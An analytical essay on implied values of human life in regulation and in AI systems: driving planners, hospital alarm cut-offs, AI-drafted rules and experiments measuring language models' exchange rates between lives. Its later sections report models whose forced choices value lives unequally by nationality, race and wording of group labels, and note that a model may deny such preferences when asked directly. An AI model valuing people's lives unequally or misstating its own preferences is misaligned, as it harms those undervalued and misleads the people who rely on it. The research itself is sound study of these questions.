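### Why a list of costs does not show anyone's value of life

Even a perfect estimate of what a measure costs per life saved doesn't show how much the regulator valued a life. This matters most for the most expensive measures, many of which no agency wanted. According to Heinzerling, nine of the ten most expensive measures in the list by Tengs and colleagues were toxin controls, and regulators never put any of the nine into effect. The most expensive of all, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per life-year, was never proposed, which shows only that EPA valued a life-year at less than that.

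Very high costs per life saved also tend to come from rules that would save hardly anyone. Morrall's formaldehyde proposal, at $72 billion per life, was expected to prevent one death in a hundred years. Arrow and colleagues quote a range from $200,000 to $6.3 trillion per life, the latter for a 1990 rule that listed certain wood-preserving wastes as hazardous. That upper figure is roughly the annual output of the American economy at the time. Such a rule may have been a poor use of money or may have had some purpose other than preventing deaths, but nobody involved thought a life was worth $6.3 trillion. Most of the expensive rules that agencies did adopt were also expected to save few lives. In Morrall's table, the ten final rules that cost more than $19 million per life account for about 200 of the 5,381 lives that all the final rules were expected to save each year.

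Low figures are equally uninformative, because the cost per life saved of an adopted rule is only a lower bound on the value the agency placed on a life. In Morrall's table, the most expensive final rule cost $132 million per life saved and the cheapest rejected rule would have cost $142 million. All 34 decisions to adopt or reject a rule are therefore consistent with every agency using the same value of life, somewhere between those two figures.

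A thousandfold spread in the cost per life saved of adopted rules is consistent with a single value of life, as long as every rejected measure costs more than every adopted one, as in Morrall's table. Agencies certainly did not decide that way, since the value would have had to exceed $130 million, which would have obliged them to adopt many measures that they never took up.

### What one agency adopted and rejected

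Van Houtven and Cropper came closer to EPA's actual values because they had data on the options the agency rejected as well as those it chose. Their data cover 39 uses of asbestos, 245 uses of pesticides on particular food crops and 40 sources of toxic air pollution. The implied values given earlier, about $49 million per cancer case for asbestos, $52 million for people who apply pesticides and $15 million for most air pollutants, come from this work.

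The difference between the asbestos and air pollution values is probably real. The 95% confidence interval for asbestos starts at $37 million, while the interval for air pollutants before the 1987 court ruling ends at about $30 million. The pesticide figure is much less certain, with a standard error of $30 million. The law on air pollutants required EPA to ignore costs, while the laws on asbestos and pesticides required it to weigh them. Surprisingly, EPA still demanded less spending per case under the stricter air pollution law, at least until the 1987 ruling.

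The gap within the pesticide decisions is far larger. The value of preventing a cancer case was at most $100,000 for people who eat food with pesticide residues, about one five-hundredth of the value for workers who apply the chemicals. This looks like a glaring inconsistency within a single actor, because the agency, the chemicals and the disease are the same.

Van Houtven and Cropper suggest a more innocent explanation. EPA calculated the risk to consumers as if residues stayed on food at the highest level the law allowed, although most residues disappear before anyone eats the food. On that assumption, macadamia nuts sprayed with a single fungicide caused 200 cancer cases a year. Officials who did not believe such numbers would have acted as if far fewer lives were at stake. If they thought the true risk was a hundredth of the official one, they would have believed that a ban that appeared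 to cost $100,000 per case actually cost $10 million per case. An implied value of life always depends on the number of deaths the decision-maker expects, and an outsider usually has only the published number.

The asbestos value has similar problems. EPA assumed that the materials replacing asbestos were harmless, and it did not allow for the delay before cancers appear. If all the cases came ten years later, discounting at 3% would raise the implied value from $49 million to $65 million. EPA also appears to have valued a case among workers at $71 million and one among other people at $34 million, but the two groups' risks are too closely correlated for the statistics to separate them reliably.

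Gillette and Hopkins cite a study that found a much lower threshold. In decisions on carcinogens at four agencies, regulators usually acted when saving a life cost less than $2 million and usually did not when it cost much more. This is hard to reconcile with a threshold of $49 million at one of the four. The sets of decisions and the methods differ, so any single implied value should be read with some caution.

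### Later rules

In *Saving Lives* (2003), Morrall covers 76 federal actions from 1967 to 2001 and argues that most of the specific criticism of his 1986 table rests on misrepresentations and mistakes. He still finds wide differences in cost per life saved, with rules aimed at accidents and heart disease costing less than rules aimed at cancer.

OMB's table of ten rules issued between 1995 and 2000 shows a narrower spread. OMB chose rules whose analyses gave enough information, so they are not a random sample. Two of them more than paid for themselves through other benefits, and two have cost ranges that start below zero. One of these ranges extends to infinity because EPA could not be sure that the chemicals the rule covers, which form when drinking water is disinfected, cause cancer. The other six rules cost between $665,000 and $12.7 million per life saved, in 2001 dollars.

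Discounting accounts for much of the highest of these six figures. OSHA expected its rule on methylene chloride, an industrial solvent, to prevent 34 deaths a year at a net cost of $112 million, or $3.3 million per death prevented. OMB assumed that the cancers would appear 20 years after exposure and discounted the deaths at 7% a year. This reduced the 34 deaths to 8.8 and raised the cost per death prevented to $12.7 million.

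With the solvent rule at $3.3 million, the cheapest and one of the most expensive of the six both come from the Department of Transportation. Padding to protect heads in car crashes cost about $700,000 per life, and a rule to protect people who work on railway tracks cost $7 million. (The second figure may be too low. OMB counts 32.6 deaths prevented, but the $62 million that the department assigned to them, at $2.7 million each, pays for only 23. That would put the cost at nearly $10 million.)

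The department adopted the railway rule even though its own analysis, which valued a life at $2.7 million, found benefits of $88 million against costs of $229 million. The analysis left out some benefits, including better morale among workers and possibly more capacity on the lines. Unless these were worth about $140 million, the decision implied a value of life well above the department's official figure.

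A sufficiently expensive rule could cause more deaths than it prevents, because compliance costs money and people with less money spend less on their own health. *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017) estimates the cost per life saved at which this happens. A summary from the Mercatus Center gives the figure as $99.3 million, or a little over $40 million in 1984 dollars. Five of Morrall's 26 final rules cost more than that per life saved, although some of them would probably fall below the limit with less discounting.

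### How much of the spread is left

Tengs and colleagues discounted future life-years at 5%, but a rough calculation can remove the effects of discounting and age by converting their medians into costs per death prevented. If an accident victim loses 41 years starting now, and a cancer victim loses 16 years starting in 30 years, preventing the accident saves 17.3 discounted life-years and preventing the cancer saves 2.5. The medians then correspond to about $830,000 per accidental death prevented ($48,000 × 17.3) and $7.0 million per cancer death prevented ($2.8 million × 2.5). Toxin control costs about 8 times as much as injury reduction per life saved, compared with 58 times per discounted life-year.

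Morrall's median for cancer rules shrinks in much the same way. If the cancers came 30 years after the spending, removing the 10% discount rate would reduce the median cost per life saved from $37.6 million to $2.2 million, about four times the median for safety rules. A 3% rate would give $5.2 million, about ten times the safety median.

The real delays vary by substance, and if agencies exaggerate cancer risks as much as Morrall believed, the true gap is wider. The medians also still include measures that no agency adopted, which makes toxin control look more expensive than it was. With those reservations, preventing a death from toxic substances seems to have cost between four and ten times as much as preventing an accidental death. Within EPA, the implied values for asbestos and air pollution differ by a factor of about three. Both gaps are much smaller than the lists suggest but many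 times larger than the present gap between the agencies' official figures.

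## How an AI system comes to carry a value of life

Depending on how people build it, an AI system that takes over safety decisions may inherit the official values of life, which now nearly agree, or the values implied by past decisions, which differ more. Someone may enter a value of life as a parameter. An engineer may choose weights for risk and delay in a cost function, the formula that a system tries to minimise. A hospital or an insurer may set the level of risk at which software raises an alarm or approves a treatment. The system may also learn from records of past decisions, without anyone choosing a value, weight or threshold.

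### Figures in regulatory analysis

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use a version of Google's AI model Gemini to write regulations. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter had told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted complete drafts within 30 days of the first idea and told colleagues, "We want good enough." A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

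A value of life can enter a rule through its economic analysis. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses*, every proposed and final rule needs one, and some of these analyses use the department's VSL. A human analyst looks up the figure in the current guidance, and an AI model can do the same if someone gives it the guidance. Otherwise the model may rely on its training text, which probably includes many years of older rules with older figures. ProPublica did not report where the department's tool gets its numbers.

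An out-of-date figure can change the result without anyone deciding that lives are worth less. The US Department of Transportation lists a VSL of $9.9 million for 2016 and $14.2 million for 2025. Suppose a rule costs $120 million and would prevent ten deaths. Its benefits would exceed its costs by $22 million with the 2025 figure, but fall short of them by $21 million with the 2016 figure.

A reviewer ought to catch such a mistake. Under the US Department of Transportation's AI policy (2026), a "qualified and responsible employee" must review and validate any AI results that go into a final document. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) recommends that agencies supervise AI much as they supervise junior staff, who can do useful analysis but need rigorous checking. Mike Horton, formerly the department's acting chief AI officer, compared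 the Gemini plan to having a high school intern do the rulemaking. A junior economist could also copy the wrong year's figure, but wouldn't produce a draft rule in 20 minutes. The faster drafts arrive, the less time a reviewer has for each.

Virginia has gone further and used AI for the cost-benefit analysis itself. *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform* describes a pilot that began in 2025, run by the state office that Bull, who wrote the paper, then directed. The tool takes about 20 seconds for a very preliminary analysis, and 15 to 20 minutes for one that searches the web for studies. When it finds no source, it makes an "educated guess" and discloses this. The results can go into a "heat map" of regulations with high costs or low benefits, and officials then examine those regulations more closely.

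The disclosure helps anyone who reads the individual analysis, but it is easily lost once the result is shown as a colour on a map. Officials also find some errors more easily than others, because they recheck only the safety rules that the map shows as not worth their cost. They will therefore review a rule if the tool guesses too low a value of life, but not if it guesses too high and makes a wasteful rule look worthwhile. Bull does say that no agency would want to rely on the tool alone.

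The tool's speed matters as much as its accuracy. Bull notes that fewer than 2% of federal regulations are "economically significant", the class for which agencies must prepare a detailed analysis. Software could go through all the others, including old rules that no economist has ever assessed, so a single guessed figure could affect the ranking of thousands of rules.

### Weights in a driving system

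A driverless car could nearly always lower its risk by going more slowly, so its software needs some way to decide when to stop trading time for safety. A common method is to generate many possible paths for the next few seconds, work out a cost for each, and follow the cheapest. In its simplest form, the cost of a path is

*w*<sub>R</sub> × *R* + *w*<sub>T</sub> × *T*,

where *R* is the risk of a death, *T* is the delay in hours, and the two *w*s are weights. The car accepts a delay when the weighted fall in risk is greater than the weighted loss of time. Its switching point is therefore *w*<sub>R</sub>/*w*<sub>T</sub> hours of delay per expected death prevented, and multiplying that by the value of an hour gives an implied value of life.

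Suppose that a car waits ten seconds at a junction to remove a 1 in 100 million risk of death. At $20 an hour, ten seconds cost about 5.6 cents, and

$0.056 ÷ (1/100,000,000) = $5.6 million.

The car's software acts as if preventing a death is worth at least $5.6 million, or about 278,000 hours (nearly 32 years) of delay. If the same car won't wait ten seconds to remove a risk of 1 in a billion, the implied value is also below $56 million.

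These bounds depend on whose time counts. If four more cars are waiting behind, each with one person inside, the delay costs five times as much and the lower bound rises to $28 million. The value of an hour is also taken from elsewhere. The US Department of Transportation issues guidance on it for economic analyses, partly because safety rules sometimes slow travel, but that guidance does not cover how to set the weights in a car.

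Researchers who publish planning methods often set these weights by judgement. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction and Application in Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses a cost function with four weights, all set by hand, for leaving the road, missing the target speed, straying from the route and the risk from other road users. *Risk-based path planning for autonomous vehicles* (2022) gives pedestrians the highest risk value, but says there are no exact rules for choosing these values and suggests that psychologists should work them out.

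Another approach caps risk instead of weighting it. *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (2019) tested this on simulated left turns. Loosening the cap made the car turn sooner but fail more often. A user can choose the cap, and that choice also implies a value of life. If loosening the cap by 1 in 100 million saves ten seconds, a user who does so values preventing a death at no more than $5.6 million.

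*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software that discards any path exceeding a maximum acceptable risk, as long as a safer one is available. From the remaining paths, it chooses the one with the lowest weighted sum of risk, discomfort and travel time. If every path exceeds the maximum, it minimises risk alone. Its value of life is therefore finite below the maximum and unlimited above it, as in EPA's treatment of toxic air pollutants after the 1987 court ruling.

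One term of the risk cost in this proposal covers the average risk to everyone nearby, another covers the inequality between their risks, and a third covers the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The software also gives less weight, though never zero, to the risk to people who are responsible for the danger, such as someone who breaks the rules by running into the road.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the method in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a "selfish" planner that considers only the car's own risk. The car's risk was similar with both, while pedestrians, cyclists and other road users faced clearly lower risks with the new method. In the few accidents that occurred in the simulation, other road users as a whole suffered about the same harm with either planner. The researchers weighted all the principles equally in the test, but only as an example. They want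 society to set the real weights and the maximum risk, perhaps differently in different countries. They point out that societies already make similar decisions when they set speed limits.

Even with the weights filled in, the proposal would not directly give a value of life. Its measure of harm runs from 0 to 1, based on the probability of a serious injury or worse, and is deliberately designed not to rank death against lifelong disability. An outsider would have to estimate how many of those injuries are fatal before calculating a value in dollars per death.

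The formula divides its terms for overall risk and inequality by the number of road users or pairs of road users, so that it works in both empty and crowded streets. As a result, if one cyclist is in danger and everybody else is safe, the cyclist's risk adds only a fifth as much to these terms when there are ten road users as when there are two. Delay presumably counts the same in both cases, so the car would, other things being equal, accept less delay to protect the same cyclist in a busier street. That would be an inconsistency within one system, and probably an unintended one.

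*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) also averages over the objects around the car, and offers three versions of the risk cost. An egoistic version counts only the risk to the car, an altruistic one counts only the risk to others, and a collective one gives both equal weight. In all three, a single number sets how much risk matters. Two cars with the same number could still behave very differently towards a pedestrian, because the egoistic version gives the pedestrian's safety no weight of its own. The formula can also discount risks further in the future, so a collision four seconds away may count for less than one a second away. The dispute over discounting future deaths concerns the same choice on a much longer timescale.

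These are research proposals, and carmakers may use none of them. Carmakers disclose little about how their cars make such trade-offs. Companies that run driverless cars in the United States report crashes to regulators, and some publish crash rates, but none appears to have published the weights in its planning software. The transport department's AI policy does not address this lack of disclosure, because it covers the department's own use of AI and excludes systems that carmakers develop.

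Patents come closest to a disclosure. *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2022), a patent granted to the driverless-car company Waymo, describes a car that weighs the information it could gain from a manoeuvre against the risk. For example, a car stuck behind a truck might change lanes to see the traffic lights. To combine the two in a single score, someone has to decide how much risk of a collision a clearer view is worth. But a company can patent a method without using it, so the patent is weak evidence of how Waymo's cars work.

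### Alarms and approvals

Hospital software often produces a risk score for each patient and raises an alarm when the score passes a cut-off. The cut-off implies a value of life even if nobody mentions money.

Suppose that the software calls a doctor whenever a patient's estimated risk of death exceeds *t*. Each call costs *c*, and it saves a fraction *q* of the patients who would otherwise have died. Among patients right at the cut-off, a call prevents *t* × *q* deaths on average, so the cost per death prevented is

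*V* = *c* / (*t* × *q*).

The hospital pays this much at the cut-off and refuses to pay more for patients below it, so *V* is its implied value of life. If each call costs $500 and calls prevent one in ten deaths, the results are as follows.

| Cut-off | Calls per death prevented, at the cut-off | Implied value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | $100,000 |
| 0.5% | 2,000 | $1 million |
| 0.035% | about 28,000 | about $14.1 million |

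To match the value HHS uses (last row), the software would have to call a doctor for any patient with a risk above roughly 1 in 2,800, which on many wards would mean nearly every patient.

A hospital with a 5% cut-off may well have chosen it because of staff capacity, so the cut-off doesn't show that the hospital values its patients' lives at $100,000. A hospital with one emergency team that can manage only 20 calls a day might choose the cut-off that produces 20. If the wards fill up, the cut-off has to rise and the implied value falls, even though nobody has changed their mind about what a life is worth. When capacity sets the cut-off, the $500 cost of a call also leaves out its main drawback, which is that the team can't be with another patient.

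Alarm fatigue works in a similar way. Staff who hear too many alarms start to ignore them, so a lower cut-off may reduce *q* for every patient, including the sickest. Fear of lawsuits works in the opposite direction. A hospital may set a low cut-off to protect itself, and some of its spending then buys legal safety.

The scores may also be wrong. If patients with a score of 5% actually have a 2% risk of dying, the implied value is $250,000 instead of $100,000. The EPA's pesticide decisions raised the same problem.

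Epic, a company that sells hospital record systems, offers a widely used warning score for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. University of Michigan researchers checked it against their own hospital's records and reported in 2021 that, at the cut-off the hospital had chosen, it flagged 18% of patients but missed two thirds of those with sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The hospital chose its cut-off from a range Epic recommended, so two hospitals can run identical software with different implied values of life. The Michigan figures are not enough to calculate such a value, because the one in eight is an average over all flagged patients, including the very ill, whereas *t* is the risk of the patients who only just triggered the alarm. Using this average as *t* would be the same error as confusing the average cost of a safety rule with its marginal cost.

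Sometimes people set a cut-off using a statistical criterion unrelated to costs. In *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)*, Yu, Dippel and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 30,021 Swedish heart-failure patients, 22% of whom died within a year. The model identifies patients who might be better off with home care than with repeated hospital stays. Because home care is not meant to prevent their deaths, the formula for *V* doesn't apply. Yu and colleagues picked the cut-off with the best F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy that treats a missed death and a false alarm as equally bad. That cut-off depends on the share of patients who die, so the same method would probably give a different result in a healthier population, even if everyone involved had the same values.

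Yu and colleagues think developers pay too little attention to such trade-offs, so they added a separate set of penalties and benefits that the project's clinicians agreed on. On a scale from −1 to 1, missing a dying patient carries a penalty of 1.0 in quality of life and 1.0 in health-care resources. Wrongly sending a patient to home care carries penalties of 0.5 and 0.25. But every patient sent to home care also receives a benefit of 1.0 in quality of life and 0.5 in resources, whether or not the prediction was right.

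Added together, these figures still give a patient sent to home care by mistake a net score of 0.75, while the same patient in standard care scores zero. A system that acted on these figures automatically would send everyone to home care, whatever their predicted risk, and a cut-off would serve no purpose. Yu and colleagues present the figures only as an example, and their system shows the costs to clinicians and leaves the decision to them.

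An insurer that reviews requests for treatment can use the same arithmetic as a hospital, with the price of the treatment as *c*. Suppose a treatment costs $40,000 and saves one in ten of the patients who would otherwise die. An insurer that approves it only for patients with a risk of death above 20% has an implied value of life of $2 million. Insurers also have their own reasons for choosing a cut-off, such as the wording of a policy or doubts about whether the treatment works. Some of their software does not estimate the risk of death.

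### Learning from past decisions

For example, naviHealth, a subsidiary of the large American insurer UnitedHealth, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital, based on the records of similar patients. A lawsuit filed in 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth used these estimates to end payment too early. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions. Even if the tool is only a guide, how long past patients stayed depended partly on what their insurers had been willing to pay for, so estimates based on those stays can reproduce old coverage limits as if they were medical needs.

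Systems like this pick up a value of life by imitation, when a developer trains a model on records of past cases to predict what people did. Van Houtven and Cropper's statistical model of EPA's asbestos bans indicates what such a system would learn. If someone used the model to advise on new bans, it would recommend them as if avoiding a cancer case were worth about $49 million, a figure that EPA never adopted. A version trained on most of the agency's air pollution decisions would use about $15 million.

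Imitation goes wrong more seriously if the people who made the decisions knew something that is missing from the records. For example, EPA's staff may have known that the official risk estimates for pesticide residues in food were far too high. A model trained on those records would learn the implied value of $100,000 per cancer case, even if the officials were really willing to pay much more. If EPA then gave the model realistic estimates, the model's advice would get worse. It would still reject any ban costing more than $100,000 per case, including bans that the officials would have approved at a cost of millions.

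A developer can also teach a system the wrong thing by choosing a convenient substitute for what matters. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues reported in *Science* on software that many American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software was meant to find the sickest patients, but it predicted how much their care would cost. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The software had learned a lower value for Black patients' health from the spending data, without anyone entering one. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

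Driving software that learns from recordings of human drivers will tend to copy how much time those drivers give up for safety, including their bad habits, unless its developers correct for this. General-purpose language models learn from large amounts of text and from people's ratings of their answers, and researchers have begun to measure the resulting rates at which these models trade off human lives.

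### What automation changes

Organisations copied values of life from one another long before they had AI. Chemical plants and refineries, for instance, rank hazards with a consequence matrix, a table that puts injuries, environmental damage and financial losses on one scale. *AI and Process Safety Ethics*, a post on an industrial safety blog, reproduces a typical matrix in which a death shares the top row with losses of $10 million or more. Because that row also includes a loss of $1 billion, it doesn't imply a precise value for a life, though the post takes the value to be $10 million. According to the post, companies often inherit such tables or copy them from competitors, and the engineers who use them rarely discuss the figures.

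The figures also go out of date. In 2012, a top row of $10 million was slightly above the transport department's VSL of $9.1 million. The same row is now 30% below the department's VSL. People in a meeting can overrule a table when its answer seems wrong, which the post argues is why the old matrices have worked tolerably well. Software that uses the table will apply it as written until somebody changes it.

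Automation also makes small choices matter more. Suppose that 100,000 cars each face the ten-second wait at a junction 100 times a day. If they all wait, passengers lose about 28,000 hours a day and about 37 fewer people die each year. Among human drivers, the impatient and the cautious partly balance each other out. In a fleet with identical software, one engineer's choice of weight can decide whether every car waits. The fleet will at least treat similar risks alike, which human drivers don't, but a mistake in the weight will affect every car.

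It can also be hard to find out where a figure came from. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concerns that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. The transport department's AI policy supports these concerns to some extent. It requires staff to archive official records, but prompts and outputs disappear after seven days. If someone typed an old VSL into a prompt and nobody treated the prompt as a record, no trace of the prompt may remain by the time the public sees the rule.

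Government purchasing rules create a further obstacle. The US housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have used an AI tool called SweetREX in rulemaking. The Center for Progressive Reform warns that such uses could create a conflict between the transparency required in rulemaking and procurement rules designed for quick commercial purchases. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, goes further. It argues that the usual rules for buying commercial products give agencies little power to demand a model's training data, weights or audit logs, and that an agency generally can't buy a model this way and also meet its legal duties in rulemaking. That claim may be too strong where AI only edits the wording, but the conflict is a serious problem if the model supplies or chooses the figures.

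*AI and Process Safety Ethics* predicts that AI will make hidden values visible, because a system that balances safety against production needs explicit weights and limits, which someone has to write down. This is true of a cost function but much less true of a system that learns from past decisions, where the value of life may be spread over millions of numbers that nobody can interpret.

But a tester can question even a system like that, whereas a committee often can't or won't answer. The tester can present the same case repeatedly, changing only the cost, to find where the answer switches from yes to no. If the implied value lies between zero and $100 million, each answer halves the range, and 20 questions narrow it to within about $100. A committee wouldn't answer that many questions, and its members would soon notice their purpose. The method assumes that the system has a single switching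 point and gives the same answer however the tester words the case. It also requires access to the software. A hospital may have access to its own alarm system, but the public doesn't have access to the planning software in a driverless car.

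## What experiments show about language models

Since 2025, several groups of researchers have questioned general-purpose language models about lives and money on a large scale. Most asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes thousands of times, then used the choices to calculate exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome a model gives up for another, such as dollars for a life or lives in one country for lives in another. Few raised a price until the model's answer changed.

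### From forced choices to an exchange rate

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) set the pattern for this work in *Utility Engineering*. They showed a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only a one-letter answer. An outcome might be receiving $5,000, or saving 500 people of some nationality from terminal illness. They usually asked each question ten times, and swapped the order of the options because some models tend to choose one letter. The result for each pair is the share of answers choosing each outcome, such as 84% for one and 16% for the other.

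The next step turns these shares into utilities, which are numbers that run higher for outcomes the model chooses more often. In the Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average *μ*, with variance *σ*². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*<sub>x</sub> − *μ*<sub>y</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>x</sub>² + *σ*<sub>y</sub>²) ),

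where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the square root equals 1, a gap of zero between the averages gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 84%. A computer adjusts all the averages and variances until the predicted shares match the observed ones as closely as possible. Only the gaps matter, since adding 5 to every utility would leave the predictions the same.

To compare groups of people, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives *N* and fitted a curve for each group:

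*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

Suppose a model picks one Japanese life over one American life 87% of the time, which corresponds to a utility gap of 1.15. Let both curves have a slope *a* of 0.5, with *b* = 1.15 for Japan and *b* = 0 for America. One Japanese life then has a utility of 1.15, and *N* American lives have the same utility when 0.5 × ln *N* = 1.15. This gives ln *N* = 2.3, so *N* is about 10.

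The exchange rate depends heavily on the slope. With a slope of 1, the same 87% gives a rate of about 3, and with a slope of 0.25 it gives about 100, because halving the slope squares the rate. A rate of ten to one can therefore come from a strong preference for one group, or from a mild preference in a model that hardly responds to the number of people. Hardly responding to the number of people would be a serious fault in a system that makes safety decisions, but it is a different fault from favouritism.

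Extrapolating the curves can also produce rates far outside the range of amounts the model chose between. One chart in the paper compares years of healthy life for well-known people and includes a rate of 6.4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, although the plotted amounts run only from about a tenth of a year to ten years. A rate of ten to one requires much less extrapolation.

A logarithmic curve is also hard to reconcile with the constant VSL that agencies use. Going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000, so each further life adds less than the one before. An analyst would have to decide how many lives are at stake before taking a rate from these curves for a cost-benefit analysis.

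### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

By this method, the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives. Nigerians ranked highest and Americans lowest of the eleven nationalities tested. The choices also implied that one atheist's life was worth about ten Christian lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

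Mazeika and colleagues had reasons to think the answers were more than noise. Across 23 models, the more capable ones were less likely to contradict themselves by choosing in a cycle, such as *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. The probability of a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models. Utilities also grew more alike as models became more capable, including across developers, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attributed to overlapping training data.

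That convergence in overall utilities is weak evidence that large models value lives similarly. If they did, organisations that let a language model value lives would end up with similar values whichever large model they bought. But two models can disagree about lives and still have similar utilities overall because they agree on other outcomes in the list of 500, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth or the gift of a coffee mug. In the example above, raising the utility of a Japanese life by 0.5 would multiply the exchange rate by 2.7 but hardly change a correlation across the whole list.

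*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam and colleagues, 2025) compared six models on 30 value-laden tasks. At least two models differed significantly on 27 of the tasks, and every model differed from every other on seven. The six included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the result doesn't rule out convergence among larger and newer models.

The appendix to *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether superficial changes affect the results. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated with the originals when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or buried the question in software logs. On close calls, GPT-4o tended to answer A whichever order the options came in, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. The researchers scored this as indifference, which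 improved their predictions of choices they had held back and so supports the scoring rule.

The wording of the question is a bigger problem. It asks which of two pieces of news the model would prefer, and doesn't say that choosing one group means letting the other die. News that 500 Nigerians have recovered from terminal illness might also suggest that Nigerian hospitals have improved. Mazeika replied to critics online that the options were meant as changes from an assumed baseline, not as mutually exclusive outcomes. But an exchange rate between lives sounds like a statement about whom the model would sacrifice, which requires mutually exclusive options. Critics who reworded the question to make the sacrifice explicit found much smaller gaps.

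Mazeika also said in the same discussion that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one. The one-letter format measures a snap judgement, and a developer who wanted a model to weigh lives would have little reason to prevent it from reasoning first.

The experiment on lives included sums of money, mainly for comparison. According to Mazeika, the models tested ranked every sum below the saved lives, which gives only a lower bound on the implied value of a life. One critic found prompts on which GPT-4o mini placed a surprisingly low dollar value on a life, and asked whether it would kill someone for $30. It probably wouldn't, because the prompts were ambiguous and a model that prefers the news that it has received $30 hasn't agreed to anyone's death.

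Mazeika and colleagues also measured how much GPT-4o discounts future money, by asking it to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of up to five years. Its choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, meaning that the yearly discount rate falls as the delay grows. Official analyses, including those in the dispute over future cancer deaths, generally apply a constant rate. The test covered only money and delays of up to five years, so it is unknown whether GPT-4o would discount future deaths in the same way.

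### A replication on newer models

In October 2025 a pseudonymous blogger applied a similar method to newer models and compared lives by race, sex and immigration status. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving a white person about an eighth as much as saving a Black person and an eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. OpenAI's GPT-5 valued non-white groups almost equally but valued white people only about a twentieth as much. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 produced results similar to GPT-5's. Only Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, valued lives almost equally across race and sex.

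On race, models from three companies in two countries resembled one another, while Anthropic's and xAI's differed from them. The blogger believed that xAI intended Grok's equal treatment and that the other companies did not intend their results. Both are guesses about training that the companies have not described.

The replication's figures give a strong reason for doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" more than any other immigration category, at over 40 times the value of native-born Americans, but ranked "illegal aliens" second from the bottom, below native-born Americans. The two phrases describe much the same people, so changing the name alone changed their value more than fortyfold. The model seems to have responded to the phrases' connotations, and racial labels have connotations too. The figures may reflect how people write about these groups more than how a model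 would treat a patient.

The Center for AI Safety, where much of the original work took place, has since moved to broader questions. Its *AI Values Dashboard*, built by Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), covers newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The researchers ask each model, for example, which of two people or countries it would rather see gain influence. The models give a brief reason before choosing. The researchers exclude refusals and report clear differences in whom the models favour. However, the dashboard does not measure how much the models value human lives, and wanting a country to have less influence is very different from valuing its citizens' lives less.

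### The same choice in five kinds of writing

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task itself, which checks with typing errors and relabelled options leave unchanged. They asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no writing task. The models could reason at some length before answering.

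The test used 50 outcomes, including preventing one death or adding one year of life in each of seven world regions, gaining or owing sums up to $100 million, saving animals, and stopping the model's own shutdown. Trhlik and colleagues had each model compare every pair of outcomes ten times in each order within each context, for a total of 122,500 answers per model. They then fitted Thurstonian utilities separately for each context.

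The broad ranking of outcomes changed little between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in two contexts, much as Mazeika and colleagues would have predicted. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the exchange rates changed much more. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" at zero and defined the exchange rate between two outcomes as the ratio of their utilities. For the median pair of outcomes, averaged over the five models, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

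| Model | Highest rate ÷ lowest, median pair | Highest rate ÷ lowest, 90th percentile | Lowest correlation between two rankings of the life outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.69 | 20.8 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.15 | 5.4 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 30B | 2.33 | 21.6 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.49 | 36.7 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.68 | 25.4 | 0.96 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the least stable exchange rates overall, although it ranked the human-life outcomes in almost the same order in every context. Its ranking of sums of money was much less stable, partly because it gave more weight to debts in the Reddit context. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the most stable rates at the median. More capable models may therefore have fewer cyclic preferences within one context but still show larger differences between contexts.

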